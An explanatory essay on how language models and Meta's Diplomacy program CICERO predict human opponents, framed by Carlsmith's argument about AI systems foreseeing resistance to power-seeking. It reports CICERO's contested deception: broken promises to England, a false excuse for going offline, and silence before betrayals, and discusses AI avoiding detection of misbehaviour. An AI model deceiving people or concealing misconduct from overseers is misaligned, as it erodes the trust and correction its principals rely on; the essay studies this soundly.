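# What wargames, negotiation games and strategic simulations show about language models' grasp of human adversaries

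## What does it mean for a language model to understand an adversary?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. For several years, researchers have been setting them against other players. Models have negotiated alliances in the board game Diplomacy, haggled with people, played rock-paper-scissors for hundreds of rounds and commanded nuclear-armed states in simulated crises. In some of these studies, researchers wanted to know whether a model could help run a military exercise; in others, they wanted to know how its choices compare with human ones. The studies also bear on a worry in AI safety about how well an AI system could foresee people's response if it tried to gain power they did not want it to have.

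Games are one of the few settings where a researcher can record a model's prediction about an adversary and then check it. The meaning of the result depends on who the adversary was and how the researcher defined success.

### Strategic awareness

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, make and carry out plans, and have what he calls strategic awareness. A planning system has strategic awareness if the world models it uses for planning are good enough to "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot" of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

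Strategic awareness comes in degrees. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests asking whether a system can predict, about as well as humans can, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The system must also use these predictions when it plans. AlphaGo fails the test because it models only the Go board. A text generator that could make both predictions but never used them to plan would also fail.

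Answering the question about the off switch requires predicting who will notice, whom they will tell, what powers they have and what they will improvise. "Resistance" here means whatever people and institutions do to block, undo or punish an actor's bid for power, including measures that did not exist beforehand. Carlsmith holds that the success of such a bid depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's own capability. He also expects weaker systems to tend to misbehave where people catch and correct them, and more strategic ones to better predict which attempts would fail that way. Visible misbehaviour could therefore become rarer while the underlying problem remains, giving humans less warning.

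In a footnote, Carlsmith raises the possibility that the awareness that lets a system see the benefits of power is closely related to the awareness that lets it avoid getting caught. If so, the second could follow soon after the first. This conjecture is open to doubt, because predicting how a particular regulator will react to a particular provocation seems to take more than the general knowledge that money and computers are useful. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that every physically possible degree of predictive ability is realistic. Studies of games can't settle the matter, but they measure how well current models predict others.

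### From history to payoff

The general name for the skill is opponent modelling: forming an estimate of what another player believes, wants and will do, and using it to choose one's own move. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, break it into steps with the help of a very small game, a repeated hide-and-seek in which both players choose between two actions at the same moment. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The hider's payoffs run the other way. Each round then has the following chain:

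history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

The player uses the history, which is the record of completed rounds, to forecast the probability that the opponent will choose a given action. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff if the forecast is right. For the seeker, that means matching the opponent's more likely choice. Both players then choose at the same time, their choices determine the payoff, and the round is added to the history.

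A language model can predict an opponent correctly and still fail to act on the prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had language models play rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds against an opponent that never changed its move. Llama 2 models predicted that move correctly 92 to 97 per cent of the time. Yet they earned 0.86 to 1.02 points a round less than the best possible player, while a player choosing at random earns 1 point less. Had they acted on their own predictions, they would have fallen short by at most 0.12 points a round. Theory of mind is the usual term for inferring another agent's beliefs, intentions and goals. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind.

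Those models are old now, but the problem has persisted. *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, a 2025 paper on decision-making, uses "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model works out what to do and then does something else. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the mismatch between predictions and actions among the criticisms of theory-of-mind tests. The gap also appears without an opponent. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, walk through a grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway. Letting the model reason before it moved brought its actions closer to its apparent beliefs but did not improve those beliefs.

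An agent's errors can arise at different steps. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) traces 653 wrong decisions by an agent that had to estimate its "equity", a poker term for a player's expected share of the pot, and then apply a stated rule. Of these errors, 37.8 per cent began with a bad estimate. In another 33.4 per cent, the agent had plausible numbers and the correct rule but announced a decision that did not follow from them. The rest were borderline cases.

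Xie and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write down its prediction, its best action and its final action in turn. When it played the seeker, its final action always agreed with what it had called the best action, but that "best action" suited its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, compared with about 500 expected by chance. When it played the hider, the figure was 959. The model may have leaned towards avoiding its opponent whatever its role. In Xie and colleagues' pilot test of the larger GPT-5.4, all 54 of its choices in each of three answer formats followed from its stated prediction. The pilot drew on only six matches, but it suggests that tests of stronger models should focus on the earlier step, in which the model predicts its opponent's move from the history of play.

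Chance affects the outcome even when the forecast is perfect. If an opponent picks one action 70 per cent of the time, a seeker who knows this and always guesses that action still loses about three rounds in ten.

A bad payoff therefore does not prove a bad forecast. A player can also do well with a poor forecast. In hide-and-seek, if the opponent goes left 90 per cent of the time, a seeker who puts the chance at 51 per cent earns exactly as much as one who puts it at 90, because any forecast above 50 per cent leads to the same choice. A player may also have no forecast at all. Mixing rock, paper and scissors evenly protects against the worst that any opponent can do and requires no thought about who the opponent is. For this reason, Wang and Liu (2025) object in *Observer, Not Player* that a win rate combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck in one number. They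 instead score only the predictions a model makes while watching two other players.

### Winning, imitating and predicting

"The model did well" can mean that it beat its opponent, that its moves over many games resembled those of a group of people, or that it predicted what a particular person or institution would do. Discussions of these studies often confuse these achievements, although a model can manage any one without the others.

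A model can beat an opponent without playing as a person would. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares people and language models against the same scripted rock-paper-scissors players. Against one script, people finished 2.0 wins ahead on average and models 4.5 ahead. Against another, people finished 6.4 wins ahead and models 6.4 behind. The two groups looked fairly similar on a coarser measure, which was whether the outcome of one round detectably influenced the next choice. It did in 36 of 90 people and 63 of 126 model runs. Someone who saw only that comparison might have accepted the models as adequate substitutes for people.

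A model can imitate a group's behavior without being able to predict what each member will do. Suppose that 40 of 100 officers in a crisis exercise order a blockade, and that a model, run 100 times on the same scenario, orders one 40 times. The model has matched the group, but it may still be unable to predict which officers will order the blockade or what would change their minds. A model could also predict choices it wouldn't make itself, just as a chess coach can foresee a beginner's blunder.

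Prediction matters most for a system trying to resist a shutdown, because it would have to anticipate the particular operators and government it faced. A record of victories would help only to the extent that they came from this kind of prediction. It is already an open question whether CICERO, the Diplomacy program that Meta built to play against people, won its games that way.

### The tests and the opponents

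Researchers have used three main kinds of test. In board games with negotiation, chiefly Diplomacy, several players make and break alliances through private talk, so a researcher can compare what they promise with what they do. Bargaining games and matrix games are much simpler. In a bargaining game, two players might divide a sum of money. In a matrix game, each player picks from a short list of options, and a table gives the payoffs for every pair of choices. This simplicity lets a researcher locate a failure precisely, but a player with only two options will often be right by luck.

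A wargame is a structured exercise in which players act as parties to a conflict and their decisions shape what follows. Crisis wargames often score moves on an escalation ladder, an ordered list that runs from concession to all-out war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave language models a ladder of 30 options and made them forecast the rival's next move before choosing their own. Wargames look most like the conflicts people care about. They are also the hardest to check against reality because, as Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, there has been no nuclear war between states to observe.

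The opponent matters at least as much as the game. Many studies use scripted algorithms. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with 15 rock-paper-scissors bots. Some followed a fixed habit 90 per cent of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the other player's last move. Others searched for patterns in the other player's moves and countered them. With a script, the researcher can know the exact probability of the next move, and so can tell a good forecast from a lucky one. But predicting a script well does not show that a model can predict a person. Xie and colleagues use more elaborate opponents that form beliefs about the player they face, but they state that these beliefs are not validated human mental states.

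Such studies can include human data without testing whether a model can predict a human being. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, 411 people played against 15 bots, and the models then played against the same bots. No model played against a person, but the results can show whether models win as often as people do, or in the same way.

Other language models are cheap opponents that can play indefinitely and, unlike scripts, can talk and threaten. But games against them show how models treat other models rather than people. Panda, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley, consider it a category error to treat such contests as wargames, because the purpose of a wargame is to draw out human judgement. A model that reads a devious rival correctly may have shown some general skill, but models learn from much the same text, so it may predict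 well merely because its rival reasons as it does. This concern is strongest in self-play, where a model faces copies of itself.

Only live people provide direct evidence of how well a model understands people. But they cost money, get tired, and make the model's forecasts harder to score. A person in a given situation acts only once, so the researcher sees the action but not how likely it was.

### Scoring a forecast

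The simplest score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the forecast and what happened. On an escalation ladder, it is measured in the ladder's points. The mean squared error squares each miss before averaging, so one large miss counts more than several small ones with the same total.

Neither number means much alone. If an opponent rarely changes course, anyone can forecast it well by saying "the same as last time". A rule of this sort is a naive baseline, and a forecast has to beat it before it shows any insight. Imagine a ladder from 0 to 1,000 and an opponent who opens at 200:

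| | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's move | 200 | 400 | 400 | 400 | | |
| Model's forecast | 250 | 300 | 350 | 450 | 62.5 | 4,375 |
| "Same as last time" | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 50 | 10,000 |

The model missed by an average of 62.5 points on a ladder of 1,000, while the naive rule missed by 50. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends dividing a forecast's error by the error of a naive rule on past data, so that a result above 1 means the forecast failed to beat the rule. The same division using only the errors in the table gives 1.25. Squaring the errors puts the model ahead, because squaring gives large misses more weight and the model's forecast partly anticipated the jump on turn 3, while the naive rule's did not. Squared error is the better score if one big surprise is worse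 than a run of small ones, as it presumably is in a nuclear crisis.

Xie and colleagues compare probability forecasts with two naive rules, one that always forecasts 50 per cent and one that repeats how often the opponent has chosen each action so far. Suppose again that the opponent picks one action 70 per cent of the time. If the researcher knows this figure because the opponent follows a script, a perfect forecast has a squared error of 0 and the 50 per cent rule has 0.04. With a live person, the researcher can only compare the forecast with the action itself, coded as 1 or 0. The average squared error, called the Brier score, is then 0.21 for the perfect forecast and 0.25 for the 50 per cent rule. The gap is still 0.04, but it takes many more rounds to detect because chance affects the score in each round.

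An average score can also hide how well a model predicts the turns that matter. The naive rule, which predicts that the opponent will do the same as last time, is wrong whenever the opponent changes course, and resistance usually begins with such a change. A model that only ties with the rule overall may therefore still be a useful forecaster if it predicts those turns correctly. A model that beats the rule only on uneventful turns would give no warning of resistance.

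## How did CICERO predict the people it played against?

During each round of talks, CICERO estimated how likely every other player was to give each plausible set of orders, and it chose its own orders in response. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) describes the system, which was built for this one game. Its language model is small, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a separate planner chooses the moves. CICERO is therefore very different from a chatbot that plays from rules given in a prompt, and its forecasts are much easier to locate.

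### The game

Diplomacy has seven players, who command Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe. Of the map's 75 regions, 34 contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Each turn begins with private talks between pairs of players, who can promise each other anything. Then all the players submit their orders at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's, and fleets can carry armies across water. When two equally supported units try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so players seldom make progress without help. Nothing enforces agreements, so an ally who has promised support may be lying or may change their mind after the conversation ends.

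Most games end without an outright winner. In the games described here, each player then gets a share of the points proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 centres, the leader has 29 per cent of the centres and gets 43 per cent of the points. Seven equally good players would average one seventh of the points each, or 14.3 per cent.

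### One turn, step by step

CICERO learned from games that people had played on webDiplomacy.net. The dataset contains 125,261 games, of which 40,408 include the players' conversations, totaling 12.9 million messages.

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example turn in which CICERO, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England. Both would do better to stop fighting, which CICERO has just proposed. Its next action depends on England's reply.

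A model trained on the human games uses the board, the recent orders and the messages France has sent and received to estimate how likely people in that situation are to give each possible set of orders. A rule that assigns a probability to every action is called a policy, and learning one by copying recorded behaviour is called behavioural cloning. There are too many possible sets of orders to consider them all, so CICERO keeps the 35 most plausible for each player.

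Imitating human play in this way is not enough by itself, because the model is easily misled by false messages. In one test position, it gave a 94 per cent probability to England sending an army to Norway. When the researchers added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead, the model gave Belgium 85 per cent, even though England had made no such agreement. People in the human games rarely send such thanks unless there has been an agreement, and the model had learned this correlation but not the causal relationship behind it.

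CICERO's planner raises the probability of orders that would serve a player's interests well and lowers the probability of orders that would serve them badly. Its prediction combines what people usually do after such a conversation with an estimate of whether this player would gain by doing something else. CICERO has no separate step that labels a message as honest or deceptive.

In the example, if England accepts and offers to withdraw its fleet from the English Channel, CICERO predicts an 85 per cent chance that the fleet will leave, and pulls back its own. If England answers that it can't trust France after so much fighting, CICERO puts the chance of an English attack at about 90 per cent and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would expose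 it too much if England broke its word.

Because players negotiate in private, Germany can't react to a deal between France and England that it doesn't know about. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore had CICERO predict each opponent separately, using only its own conversation with that opponent and assuming that the remaining players followed a simpler policy that ignored dialogue. To allow for deals between other players that it never saw, CICERO also drew 1,000 combinations of their orders and gave more weight to those in which the players acted together in ways that are common in such positions.

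CICERO selects the orders with the highest expected score against this combined forecast. It gives a small bonus to orders that a person would be likely to give after the same conversation, which matters mainly when several options are about equally good.

When CICERO writes a message, its planner gives the language model an "intent", a set of planned actions for CICERO and the recipient. CICERO's actions are the orders it currently plans to give. The recipient's actions are the set of orders that would help CICERO most, chosen from those the recipient could plausibly be persuaded to give. For example, if the intent has CICERO entering Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the language model might write a request for support into Bulgaria.

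The language model had to learn how intents relate to messages, but the human games had no labels for the intent behind each message. The researchers used another model to infer the players' intended orders from the conversation up to that point. To keep lies from confusing this second model, they excluded from its training the 5 per cent of turns in which a player's words seemed to match their orders least. In a small test of 194 messages, the inferred orders included those discussed in the message 97 per cent of the time.

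Before CICERO sends a message, 16 classifiers check it for nonsense, such as a reference to a fleet that doesn't exist. In the live games they rejected just over half of all candidate messages. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent. A third filter models the opponent. When the wording could make a real difference to CICERO's prospects, this filter takes eight candidate messages, predicts how the recipient would act after reading each one, and discards the three that would leave CICERO worst off. This stops CICERO, for instance, from telling a neighbour which of their territories it is about to attack.

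CICERO repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan when time runs out. Its forecasts are short-range, accounting for how a message will affect this turn's orders but not how a broken promise will affect the relationship over the rest of the game. Past betrayals can still influence its predictions, because the imitation model takes earlier messages and orders as input and was trained on how people behaved after similar ones.

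### The planning rule

The method for adjusting the forecasts comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, who called it piKL. It treats each player as wanting two things at once, a high score and a way of playing close to human habit. Write τ for the habitual policy, which is the output of the imitation model, and Q(a) for the score the player can expect after action a. The player then chooses the policy π that maximises

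Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·D(π‖τ)

The first term is the expected score. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)), which measures how far π departs from τ. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as π gives more weight to actions that are rare under τ. λ sets how heavily departures from τ are penalized.

The best policy follows in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the player can only raise one by lowering another. At the optimum, no such shift can help, which means that Q(a) − λ·log(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

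π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

The calculation starts with the habitual probability and scales it up or down according to the expected score. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results then gives actual probabilities.

In an invented example, an ally can either keep an alliance or betray it. People in similar positions keep the alliance 80 per cent of the time, so τ is 0.8 for keeping it and 0.2 for betraying it. The ally's expected share of the points is 0.30 if it keeps the alliance and 0.40 if it betrays it. The odds of betrayal start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the rule multiplies them by exp(0.10/λ).

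| λ | Multiplier | Odds of betrayal | Predicted chance of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 37 | 97% |

When λ is 1, the extra tenth of the points barely raises the predicted chance of betrayal above the habitual 20 per cent, but when λ is 0.02, the same gain makes betrayal almost certain.

Conversation affects the prediction through τ. Suppose the ally now promises to stay loyal, and that people who have just made such a promise betray only 5 per cent of the time. The predicted chance of betrayal drops from 40 to 13 per cent with λ at 0.1, but only from 97 to 89 per cent with λ at 0.02. A promise therefore changes the prediction much less for a calculating player with a lot to gain than for one who mostly follows habit.

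The example takes the two scores as given, but in the game the value of a betrayal depends on what the victim does, which depends on what the victim expects. The planner starts with a guess about how both players will act, works out the expected scores and adjusts both policies by the rule. It repeats the last two steps for 256 rounds and averages the results.

No single λ fits everyone, so Bakhtin and colleagues used six equally likely values, which they describe as types of player, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. They raised λ in volatile positions because they had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to differences in score when a lot is uncertain. They also multiplied it by ten on the first turn because human openings vary widely. They set λ at 0.003 for choosing CICERO's own orders, near the end of the range where players calculate most. *Human-AI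 Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, using different values of λ to represent players of different skill.

The rule assumes that people follow habit, and that they depart from it more readily the more points they stand to gain. CICERO's own evaluation determines that gain, so the rule can't distinguish a player who misjudges the position from one who judges it correctly but cares less about points. The rule has no separate term for spite. If people in the recorded games tended to take revenge even when it lost them points, τ includes that tendency; otherwise the rule gives such revenge a low probability. An action with zero probability under τ stays at zero, however many points it would gain.

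CICERO also assumed the same mix of types for every opponent. It could respond to what a player had said and done during the game, but it did not infer over several turns that a particular player had, say, a low λ.

Even so, the rule seems to describe people better than imitation does. In Diplomacy without communication, Jacob and colleagues found that it could predict human moves at least as accurately as the imitation model while playing much better. Strong players avoid blunders that an imitation of average play would include, and the rule can capture this because it makes bad moves less likely.

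### Why practice against itself was not enough

Programs for chess, Go and poker reached superhuman strength largely by playing against themselves. This works in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games, like rock-paper-scissors, have a strategy that on average does not lose to any opponent, if neither side starts with an advantage.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well this approach worked in Diplomacy. "No-press" means the players can't send messages and communicate only through their moves. The program, DORA, learned entirely from self-play, without data from human games. It played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, and averaged 78 per cent of the points after a statistical correction for luck.

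In the full seven-player game, however, one copy of DORA scored 11.0 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games. That is below the 14.3 per cent of an equal player. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. Each program did better when most of the other players were copies of itself. Two versions of DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training could not cooperate either. When one copy of either version played six of the other, the lone copy scored 7.5 per cent in one arrangement and 3.2 per cent in the reverse.

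Support orders explain this. When two allies attack a third player, one has to move and the other has to support exactly that move. It may matter little which of them does which, as long as both expect the same thing. Human players have settled on conventions for this over many years. A program that practises only with itself also settles on conventions, but nothing steers it towards the human ones. The problem is extreme in conversation, because nothing would lead copies of a program that have never seen English to invent it.

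*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament in which 62 people played 200 games, each with six people and one program. The players knew that a program was taking part but not which power it controlled. DORA played 50 of these games, and its average score was 13 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points. It ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Two versions of Diplodocus, which was trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from how people play, averaged 27 and 26 per cent and ranked first and third.

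DORA's result was mediocre. Its 13 per cent is within the margin of error of an equal share, and it looks bad mainly in comparison with what the same method achieved with two players. The margins of error are also too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people in the tournament, but it seems safe to conclude that Diplodocus was much better than DORA.

A fourth entrant, BRBot, had learned the best response to a pure imitation of human players, which treated them as acting only from habit. It averaged 23 per cent and came sixth, so even a crude model of people apparently gave a large advantage over having none. The further gain from allowing for players who think about their own interests was too small for this tournament to confirm, although Diplodocus, which did allow for this, also beat BRBot clearly in games among programs.

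The researchers also tested prediction directly by checking how often each program's most probable move matched the person's move in roughly 630 human games that the imitation model had not seen in training. DORA's policy moved away from human play as it trained, as did that of a related program that started from the human policy but was then free to change. Diplodocus grew much stronger while still predicting human moves well. Starting from human data was therefore not enough, and the program also had to be kept close to human play throughout training.

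CICERO's designers followed the same principle. It is fairly clear that the program's expectations about what players do, and what they mean when they write to each other, came from the archive of human games. Its language model had earlier learned general English from internet text. CICERO learned to judge how good a position was through self-play, in which every simulated player stayed close to human habits. These games contained no conversation. The imitation policy used in them covered all seven players jointly, so it reflected how allies coordinate their moves but did not model the messages they use to do so.

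This form of self-play improved CICERO's play. Bakhtin and colleagues found that CICERO scored 32.0 per cent in simulated games against six programs that only imitated people, but 25.8 per cent when they replaced its evaluation of positions with one learned from human games alone. Self-play made CICERO better at calculating which moves would benefit it, but could not have supplied the human habits to which it applied that calculation. Using the same method on a different kind of opponent would require a comparable record of how that opponent behaves, and few conflicts outside of games have been repeated a hundred thousand times under the same rules.

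### The 2022 league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games of "blitz" Diplomacy in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. Each round of negotiation lasted five minutes, so a game took less than two hours. CICERO sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game. Its 82 opponents could not see one another's usernames, and nobody told them that one of the players was a program, although the website carries a general notice that it takes part in AI research. The researchers withheld this partly because some people in earlier experiments without dialogue had tried to identify the program in order to attack it. They told all the players after the study ended.

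Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO averaged 25.8 per cent of the points over 40 games, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent. The seven players' shares in each game add up to 100 per cent, so the opponents' average follows from CICERO's. A comparison with 14.3 per cent, the share each player would average if all seven were equally good, is more informative, and CICERO scored well above that.

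It also ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. The full list of scores in the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues bears this out, and shows how much depends on whom one counts:

| Participants counted | CICERO's rank |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10th of 83 |
| More than one game | 4th of 46 |
| Five games or more | 2nd of 19 |

Six of the nine people above CICERO on the full list had played only once, and one good game can put a player near the top. Only one person ahead of it had played at least five games, and that player averaged 35 per cent over 11 games. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The tournament had 21 participants and ranked them by their best three games.

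No message during the games suggested that a player thought they were dealing with a program, although one person voiced a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts in a chat after a game. The researchers think the time limit helped CICERO avoid detection. It sometimes contradicted itself or described the board wrongly, but people in a hurry make such mistakes too. Players go into more detail in longer negotiations, which the researchers expected to be harder for CICERO.

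CICERO played at the level of a strong human competitor against people of widely varying ability who had chosen to play in a fast online league. But the league's scores did not measure how accurately it predicted other players. Researchers have since disputed how much of its success came from predicting people and whether it deceived them.

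## Did CICERO win by reading people or by calculating moves?

A Diplomacy player can gain by calculating moves well, by predicting other players' orders, or by persuading them to change those orders. CICERO's planner combines calculation and prediction, so it could have won by predicting people even if its messages were worthless.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much CICERO's messages helped it. They had CICERO play against copies of itself with different abilities to communicate, and then against people who knew that some of their opponents were programs.

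### Games between copies of CICERO

The copies played 180 games. In each, three could send messages and the other four could only give orders. In 60 games, the three wrote ordinary English. In another 60, only messages that a parser could translate into game actions got through. In the last 60, the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old human games. These matched the year and the countries of the sender and recipient, so they looked like Diplomacy talk but were unlikely to fit the position on the board.

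Each game stopped after 14 movement turns. A regression then separated the effect of the messages from the effect of the country each copy played. The best kind of communication, which was limited to game actions, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 centres (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 3.6).

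The estimated effect of talk is tiny by comparison, but the interval is wide. An equal share of the 34 centres is about 4.9, so the result is compatible with talk raising an average player's holdings by almost a fifth or lowering them by a tenth.

The experiment also tested conversation only between copies of CICERO. The copies use the same planner and the same assumptions about how others will play, so each can predict much of what another will do without being told. People don't share those assumptions, so a message to a person might prevent a misunderstanding that wouldn't arise between two copies. The self-play games do show that CICERO could compete with copies of itself without meaningful conversation.

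### Two dozen games against people

For the second part of the study, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Two to four people played in each of 24 games, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and played for more than 200 hours, while CICERO filled 99 seats.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59 per cent of the seats and would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. The average number of centres held at the end is a fairer comparison. CICERO did better than people with every country, though the margin varied a lot. As Austria, CICERO averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0, while as Italy, CICERO averaged 4.1 and people 3.9. Some of this lead may have come from having several copies of CICERO in each game, which had also helped DORA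 and SearchBot in games without messages.

To measure influence, the researchers needed to know what players would have done without the conversation. They had people enter provisional orders before each round of talks, and they logged CICERO's plans. A parser translated the messages into moves, which the researchers compared with the provisional and final orders.

Suppose England suggests that Germany move a fleet to Sweden. If Germany had planned to send it to the North Sea but sends it to Sweden after the talks, England has persuaded Germany. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden and then attacks Norway, Germany has broken a commitment. The rates for each pair of players were as follows:

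| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| CICERO to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People and CICERO each tried to persuade others in about 8 per cent of their messages, but people were roughly twice as successful as CICERO at persuading other people. This may be because CICERO's arguments were worse or because people distrusted anyone they took for a program. In a survey with 42 responses, 52 per cent disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AI players, while 31 per cent disagreed when asked about other players.

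CICERO could also predict other players' moves well and still have a low persuasion rate. When it asks for a move that the recipient had already planned, the request may help both players coordinate, but it doesn't count as persuasion under this definition because the recipient didn't change their mind.

CICERO had fewer detected broken commitments per message than people did, but this is weak evidence that it was more honest. It sent about 205 messages per seat, while people sent about 107, which lowers its rate per message. The counts per seat are nearly equal, at 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for people. The detector was also unreliable. When experts checked 4,792 messages, they agreed with only 20 of the 39 broken commitments it flagged and found 8 that it had missed. It also can't detect a false promise of alliance unless the promise names a move.

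People also labelled their own lies and the messages they thought were lies. They suspected 14.4 per cent of the messages they received from CICERO and 7.1 per cent of those from other people. They admitted to lying in 273 of the messages they sent to CICERO (5.3 per cent) and 45 of those they sent to people (2.0 per cent). Recipients caught five of the 45 lies people told each other and wrongly suspected more than 150 other messages. These labels are rough, since experts who checked a sample often disagreed with them. Still, if people are this bad at spotting one another's lies, a program may not need much insight into people to compete with them.

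The study does not show whether CICERO would have done worse against people if it had communicated less. To find out, Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed playing another five to ten games against people with CICERO's messages limited to game actions. If it won just as often, its messages would be unlikely to explain its success. Its predictions still could, because the planner would still forecast everyone's orders.

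### Why players recognised the program

In the same games, people also had to guess which of their opponents were programs. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of programs that players found, and is 1 at best. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn of movement to 0.81 at the end. Even people playing against CICERO for the first time reached 0.77.

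The researchers conclude that players can reliably identify CICERO, but this is less impressive given that about two thirds of each person's opponents were programs. If the score measures how well players detected programs, as seems likely, then someone who called every opponent a program would also score about 0.8. The early score of 0.58 suggests that players didn't start out doing this. They may have learned to recognise CICERO as the game went on, or just become more willing to call an opponent a program. Only 29 per cent of survey responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs."

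In the 2022 league, by contrast, CICERO went almost unnoticed. Players had little reason to look for a program, and they had five minutes for each round of talks rather than ten. They also couldn't notice the same habits in several opponents at once. Above all, the organisers didn't ask players to classify their opponents, so a player who found CICERO's messages odd didn't have to say so. These differences make the two results easier to reconcile. CICERO could pass as a person among people who weren't looking for a program, which is much easier than fooling people who are.

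### Did CICERO plan its betrayals?

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read transcripts of CICERO's games and called it an expert liar. In their main example, CICERO, playing France, discussed an attack on the North Sea with Germany, then promised England support if anyone attacked there. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO can't merely have changed its mind, because it planned the attack before making the promise.

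CICERO's developers had described the program very differently. In a Reddit question session, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that CICERO might change its mind about its moves but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a team member, added that it only "lied" by accident, because it meant each message when it sent it and its plan changed later. This claim relies on CICERO basing its messages on its current plan.

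The order of the conversations does not rule out a change of plan. CICERO replans with every message, so discussing an attack with Germany does not commit it to attacking. A message from England could have made support look like the better option, and the next message from Germany could have made attacking look better again. *we need to talk about cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines the exchange and accepts that this is technically possible, but argues that it is an absurd way to think about deception because England is misled just as badly either way.

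CICERO could have replanned after making the promise, but that doesn't prove it did. We would need a record of its plan when it made the promise. If it planned to support England, the promise was sincere in the developers' narrow sense. If it planned to attack, the mechanism for keeping its messages consistent with its plans had failed. Neither the transcript that Park and colleagues argue from nor the developers' general assurance settles which it was.

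CICERO did occasionally send other players messages that contradicted its plan, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. In a test of 126 game situations, experts judged 93 per cent of its messages consistent with its plan before any filtering. In another test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught 65 per cent of them. The program that wrote the message to England could also see CICERO's whole conversation with Germany, and it had learned from human games in which players deceive each other.

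The mechanism also applied only to planned moves. When a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A change of plan can't explain that message. But it doesn't show that CICERO was scheming to win the player's trust either, because a person who had left for ten minutes might well have written the same thing.

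*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour. In it, Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop CICERO, recalls that it often stopped writing to a player once it had decided to betray them. It generated honest messages about its plan, and the filter rejected them all because sending them would harm its position. After a move that annoyed an ally, it quite often opened the next round by apologising for not seeing the ally's message in time. The ally often forgave it, provided it didn't use the excuse repeatedly.

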